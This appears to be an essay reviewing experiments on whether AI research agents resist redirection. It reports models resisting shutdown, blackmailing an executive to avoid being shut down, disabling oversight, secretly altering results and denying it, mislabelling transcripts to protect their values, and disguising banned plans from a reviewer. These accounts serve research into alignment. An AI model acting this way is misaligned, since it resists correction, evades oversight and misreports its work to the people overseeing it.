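Researchers have studied shutdown more than reassignment. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they were told that running it again would trigger a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

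Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

According to Thorstad, Google DeepMind's interpretability team then clarified the instructions further by telling three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep asking for the next problem. The resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that after the shutdown they would be deleted and replaced by a more capable system.

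That second result is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive, since the prospect of deletion should have made them resist more. A simpler explanation is that they had been told to solve the problems and didn't realise that the shutdown took priority. However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Palisade Research, which ran an earlier version of the maths experiment, found more resistance when models learned that they would never run again. Both findings could be right if the prospect of deletion matters only when the instructions are ambiguous.

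Thorstad also points out that the results come from one task, that resisting did no significant harm, and that the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came largely from one of the 13 models.

Principals who redirect a research AI should therefore say that the new assignment replaces the old one and what the AI must do to hand over its work. But a resistance rate of 0% doesn't show that a model has no reason to resist, since a strong habit of obeying clear orders could outweigh such a reason.

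### Giving a model a goal of its own

Other experiments gave a model a goal that conflicted with its principals' plans. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described tests of whether models would act like a trusted employee who turns against the company. In the best-known scenario, summarised in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a model handling a fictional company's email discovers that an executive plans to shut it down that day and that he is having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. An instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

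Blackmail in this scenario could serve either the model's assigned goal or its continued operation, so it isn't clear from the result alone which one mattered. Anthropic also knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time, and the researchers had deliberately closed off less harmful options. Anthropic later trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate for more recent Claude models is at or near zero.

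A 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 is more informative about goals, because Apollo Research varied how strongly it told the model to pursue one. With a strongly worded goal, o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, compared with less than 1% without that wording. In a separate test, where o1's assigned goal conflicted with what the user wanted, it secretly altered the results to favour the assigned goal in 19% of cases. When researchers later asked what it had done, it denied the action or gave another explanation 99% of the time.

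Principals could create the same conflict by accident. If they tell an AI to do whatever it takes to make activation-reading work for detecting lies, and a month later ask it to compare activation-reading with questioning, they have given it a reason to alter the comparison. "Find a reliable way to detect lies" would be a safer instruction.

### Changing only the consequence

In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues kept the evidence the same and changed the consequences of the model's answer. A model acting as a judge read a transcript in which another model refused an instruction from its operator, such as an instruction to help with an experiment designed to distress AI systems. The judge had to say whether the other model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

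In the standard version, the judge learned that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models to avoid that behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. Its error rate fell to 16.7% in the reversed version, where developers would discourage whatever the judge labelled compliant, and was 27.8% when no consequence was stated. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of attempts in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed one.

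The judges often knew the right answer. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT", considered what that label would teach future models, and then chose the other label. This is good evidence that a stake can change what a model reports without changing what it believes. A disinterested predictor would have given the same label in all three versions.

A research AI is in a similar position if it has to rate its own method and knows that a low rating will end the project. But the experiment used only 18 transcripts, which Lynch and colleagues chose because they involved values that Claude models tend to defend. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time, and might do so more often on questions involving values that they defend more strongly.

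The judges gave wrong labels partly because they had only two to choose from. When Lynch and colleagues let them decline, the Claude judges mostly did, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts. Defining "non-compliant" more strictly, without the option to decline, cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%. With that definition, it gave no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, usually because it refused. Refusals are inconvenient, but the principals can see that they need to get the answer from someone else.

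### Influencing the people who decide

An AI has no need to resist redirection if it can persuade its principals not to redirect it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made a financial decision with help from an AI that argued for a predetermined ranking of the options. The AI compared the options selectively, suggested criteria that suited its ranking and repeated its reasons. People's own rankings moved towards the AI's, and moved further when it used personal information about them, even though they noticed it doing so. The personal information added no new evidence and didn't change how trustworthy or competent people thought the AI was.

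The researchers chose the AI's ranking, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI would develop a preference and push it unprompted. Principals who know a research field well may also be harder to sway. Still, persuasion of this kind could weaken their oversight without anyone disobeying an order. Suppose principals are right 80% of the time on their own, and an overconfident AI is right 60% of the time. If they adopt the AI's view in a random half of their decisions, they will be right only 70% of the time.

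People deciding whether to redirect an AI could guard against its influence by writing down their own view before they read its case. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends measuring how far people move from an initial judgement, because their impressions of the AI don't reveal its influence.

Research agents already occasionally try to mislead a reviewer. Chen and colleagues had a second model approve each method's code before an agent could use it. They later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most cases involved rerunning the same model to get a lucky score, but in eight the agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. One planned to vary the wording of its training data enough that it could defend the data as "a generic pressure pattern". None of these disguised plans reached the top three on its leaderboard. The agents seem to have been trying to raise their scores,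 and they showed no sign of protecting a favourite method.

### Starting from a human's idea

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it matters who chooses the direction. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety and started 30 runs, each from one of the ideas. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. An agent that received a human idea had to implement it faithfully before improving it. After a fair try, it could abandon the idea if something else clearly did better. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five different human ideas to five agents working together didn't help either.

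If an agent does equally well from either starting point, a solver loses almost nothing by accepting its principals' choice. But these agents were free to abandon the human idea, unlike a redirected AI. They could also tell quickly whether an idea worked, because each training run took only about 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues also caution that the comparison doesn't show whether human ideas help, because every agent had read the same survey of human research before it began.

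The agents may well have better judgement than people on problems like these. Their best method beat the best human idea on all seven alignment failures for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, since each winning method was the best of about 150 and the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, people did have time to revise. Two researchers spent seven days on methods for training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and closed 23% of the target performance gap. Claude agents closed 97% after five more days, with 800 hours of combined work. An AI might be right to trust its own judgement over its principals' on a problem like this. Neither study provides much evidence about choosing between directions when nobody can score the results.

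Chen and colleagues' agents also had habits that could be mistaken for conviction. When they worked on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which the published literature favoured. But on two other problems they switched from one type of training to another once the second scored better. An agent would behave this way if it cared more about solving the problem than about promoting the first type of training. However, a public leaderboard showed the agents which type scored better, and because each iteration began in a fresh session, they had little time to become attached to any approach.

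### How existing beliefs bend research

If an AI overrules its principals because its confidence in its own view exceeds their reliability, it will do harm if that confidence is inflated. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures one way a model's confidence could become inflated. A rational person who expects to be more confident after thinking a question over should already be more confident, so nobody should be able to predict from their current credence which way it will move next. The Martingale score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a model's credence from its starting credence. A rational reasoner's score is zero. If a model's score is 0.1, its credence will rise by 0.05 more, on average, when it starts at 0.8 than when it starts at 0.3.

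He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, contentious opinions and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, which means that reasoning in writing tended to strengthen the models' first opinions. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.086 for paper decisions, which are the closest of the three subjects to judging a research direction. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. When two copies of a model debated, the effect was no longer statistically detectable for forecasting questions but persisted for papers.

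A positive score could also mean that the first answers were too cautious and that further thought rightly made the models more confident. But setups with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts, which is evidence against this explanation. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old, and the results may not hold for the systems that do research now.

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical data under different labels, in 1,800 runs covering medicine, elections and military forecasts. In the medical task, agents analysed 20,000 artificial patient records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records labelled the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or just "exposure X". When Yang asked beforehand which of these was most likely to cause throat cancer, all four agents ranked alcohol first and vaccination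 last.

The exposure caused cancer in these data. A correct analysis would reveal this, but one that also adjusted for later medical visits and medication would hide it. Three of the four agents reliably found the harm when the exposure was labeled alcohol but not when it was labeled vaccination. GLM-5.2 found it in 100% of runs with the alcohol label and in 12% with the vaccination label.

Yang then built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same flawed analysis made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent chose the flawed analysis for its final answer.

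| Agent | Harmful, labelled alcohol | Harmful, labelled vaccine | Harmless, labelled alcohol | Harmless, labelled vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In both datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 chose the flawed analysis more often for the label where its result fit their existing beliefs. A belief that vaccine records need a different kind of analysis would not explain this on its own, because it should have led them to choose the flawed analysis more often for vaccines in both datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern only in the first dataset. After finding the correct analysis there, it ran an average of 4.5 further commands when the label was vaccination and 1.1 when it was alcohol.

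Yang regards this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning a biased search for support for what one already believes. Some of the behavior seems defensible, because a result that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely than most to be a mistake, so it makes sense to check it more carefully. But the agents then reported a flawed analysis as their best reading of the data. Someone who wanted to know what the data showed would get an answer mixed with the agent's prior opinion, and might then add their own to it.

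Nobody had rewarded these agents for clearing vaccines, so a belief may be enough to slant an agent's research even when the agent has no obvious stake in the result. An AI convinced that activation-reading works could slant its experiments in the same way. Suppose it accepts every success but reanalyses every failure, and the second analysis turns 30% of failures into apparent successes. A method that succeeds in 40% of experiments would then appear to succeed in 58% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3).

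This isn't inevitable. Yang found that GPT-5.6 Sol often applied a fixed rule whatever the intermediate results were, though its conclusions about elections still leaned towards its beliefs. Clearer instructions also helped. GLM-5.2 found the harm from vaccination in 28% of runs when the task specified exactly which effect to estimate, and in 46% when the task also specified which measurements came after the exposure. Principals could ask an AI to commit to its analysis before it sees any results. Chen and colleagues did something similar by having agents write and freeze a description of each method before testing it.

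An agent's conclusions can also depend on what people tell it to expect. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents judge whether a signal could help investors time the market. Given identical data, Claude Opus concluded that the signal could help in 32% of cases when told this was very unlikely, 46% when told nothing about what to expect, and 61% when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal. Two other agents' conclusions shifted even more. Some shift is reasonable, because a report of earlier research is evidence. But if principals tell an AI that questioning is the better method, they shouldn't treat its later agreement as an independent opinion. They could instead ask a copy that hasn't heard their view.

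Political slant in a prompt seems to have less effect on the newest agents. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents studied how immigration affects support for welfare policies. The same analysis, which found a negative effect, was the lead result in 13 of 20 runs with a prompt that favoured immigration and 11 of 20 with a prompt that opposed it. A claim about what the evidence shows may influence a research agent more than an attitude it has been told to adopt.

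Rewards can also distort a model's reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviours over others, and then given written principles that conflicted with the rewarded behaviour. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what they did. An AI rewarded for getting methods to work might similarly interpret an order to switch to questioning as allowing one last activation experiment.

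Principals may be able to detect such reasoning from a model's activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one answer. The models sometimes adopted that answer and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could predict this before the models wrote any reasoning, about as well as another language model could after reading all of it. Classifiers that used activations from after the reasoning did better than the language model that read it. Planted hints are much easier to study than a preference that develops over months of research, because researchers know which answers the hints affected and can train classifiers on those answers.

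### A test that would separate belief from stake

A direct test of redirection could change one thing at a time, as the judge experiment did. The agents would choose a direction themselves, work on it for several weeks and defend it in writing. Their principals would then order them to switch for a reason unrelated to which method is better, such as needing the computing power elsewhere. If the reason did concern the methods' merits, an agent might comply only because it had been persuaded that the new direction was better.

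The researchers would vary the evidence for the alternative, whether an equally good team takes over the old direction, and who gets the credit if that team succeeds. The table shows how much each kind of AI gains by resisting, using the earlier figures. The AI gives activation-reading a 0.6 chance of success, and resistance works half the time and lowers the AI's payoff by 0.05. An extra column covers an AI that wants credit for making activation-reading work.

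| Condition | Partisan | Solver | Wants credit | Instruction-follower | Disinterested AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over; alternative has a 0.1 chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| Nobody takes over; alternative has a 0.4 chance | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| Nobody takes over; alternative has a 0.7 chance | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| Team takes over and gets the credit; alternative has a 0.4 chance | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.25 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
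| Team takes over and the AI gets the credit; alternative has a 0.4 chance | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.05 |

Better prospects for the alternative project would persuade only the solver to switch. A capable team would satisfy the partisan, but an AI that wanted credit would keep resisting until its principals promised to name it as the discoverer. The instruction-follower and the disinterested AI would never gain by resisting. The principals could tell these two apart by making the switch slightly laborious, for instance by including a broken link to the new project's data in the order. The instruction-follower would report the link and ask for a new one, while the disinterested AI would have no reason of its own to do so.

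Open refusal would probably be rare, so the researchers would need to look for milder resistance. They could check whether the agent's handover notes include its failed experiments, how much computing time still goes to the old method, and how well the agent does on the new one. To judge its performance on the new method, they would need a comparison, such as a fresh copy of the same model that works on questioning but has never worked on activation-reading.

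Experimenters should also ask each agent how likely activation-reading is to work if someone pursues it for another six months, since that likelihood doesn't depend on who gets the credit. If agents give higher answers when their own credit depends on the project continuing, their stake is changing the beliefs they report, and principals can't take those estimates at face value. Asking a fresh copy that has read the same logs would show whether the agent was already overconfident before the order.

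The test would need more runs than the 20 per model that Lynch and colleagues used. It would take about 58 runs in each condition, or 290 for the five in the table, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between resistance rates of 25% and 50%. That would be expensive if every run lasted weeks. A laboratory could spread the cost by running the test as part of its ordinary research. Whenever its principals had no strong view about whether an agent should switch, they could decide by tossing a coin. The agents would then have less reason to suspect a test, because the orders and the research would both be real.
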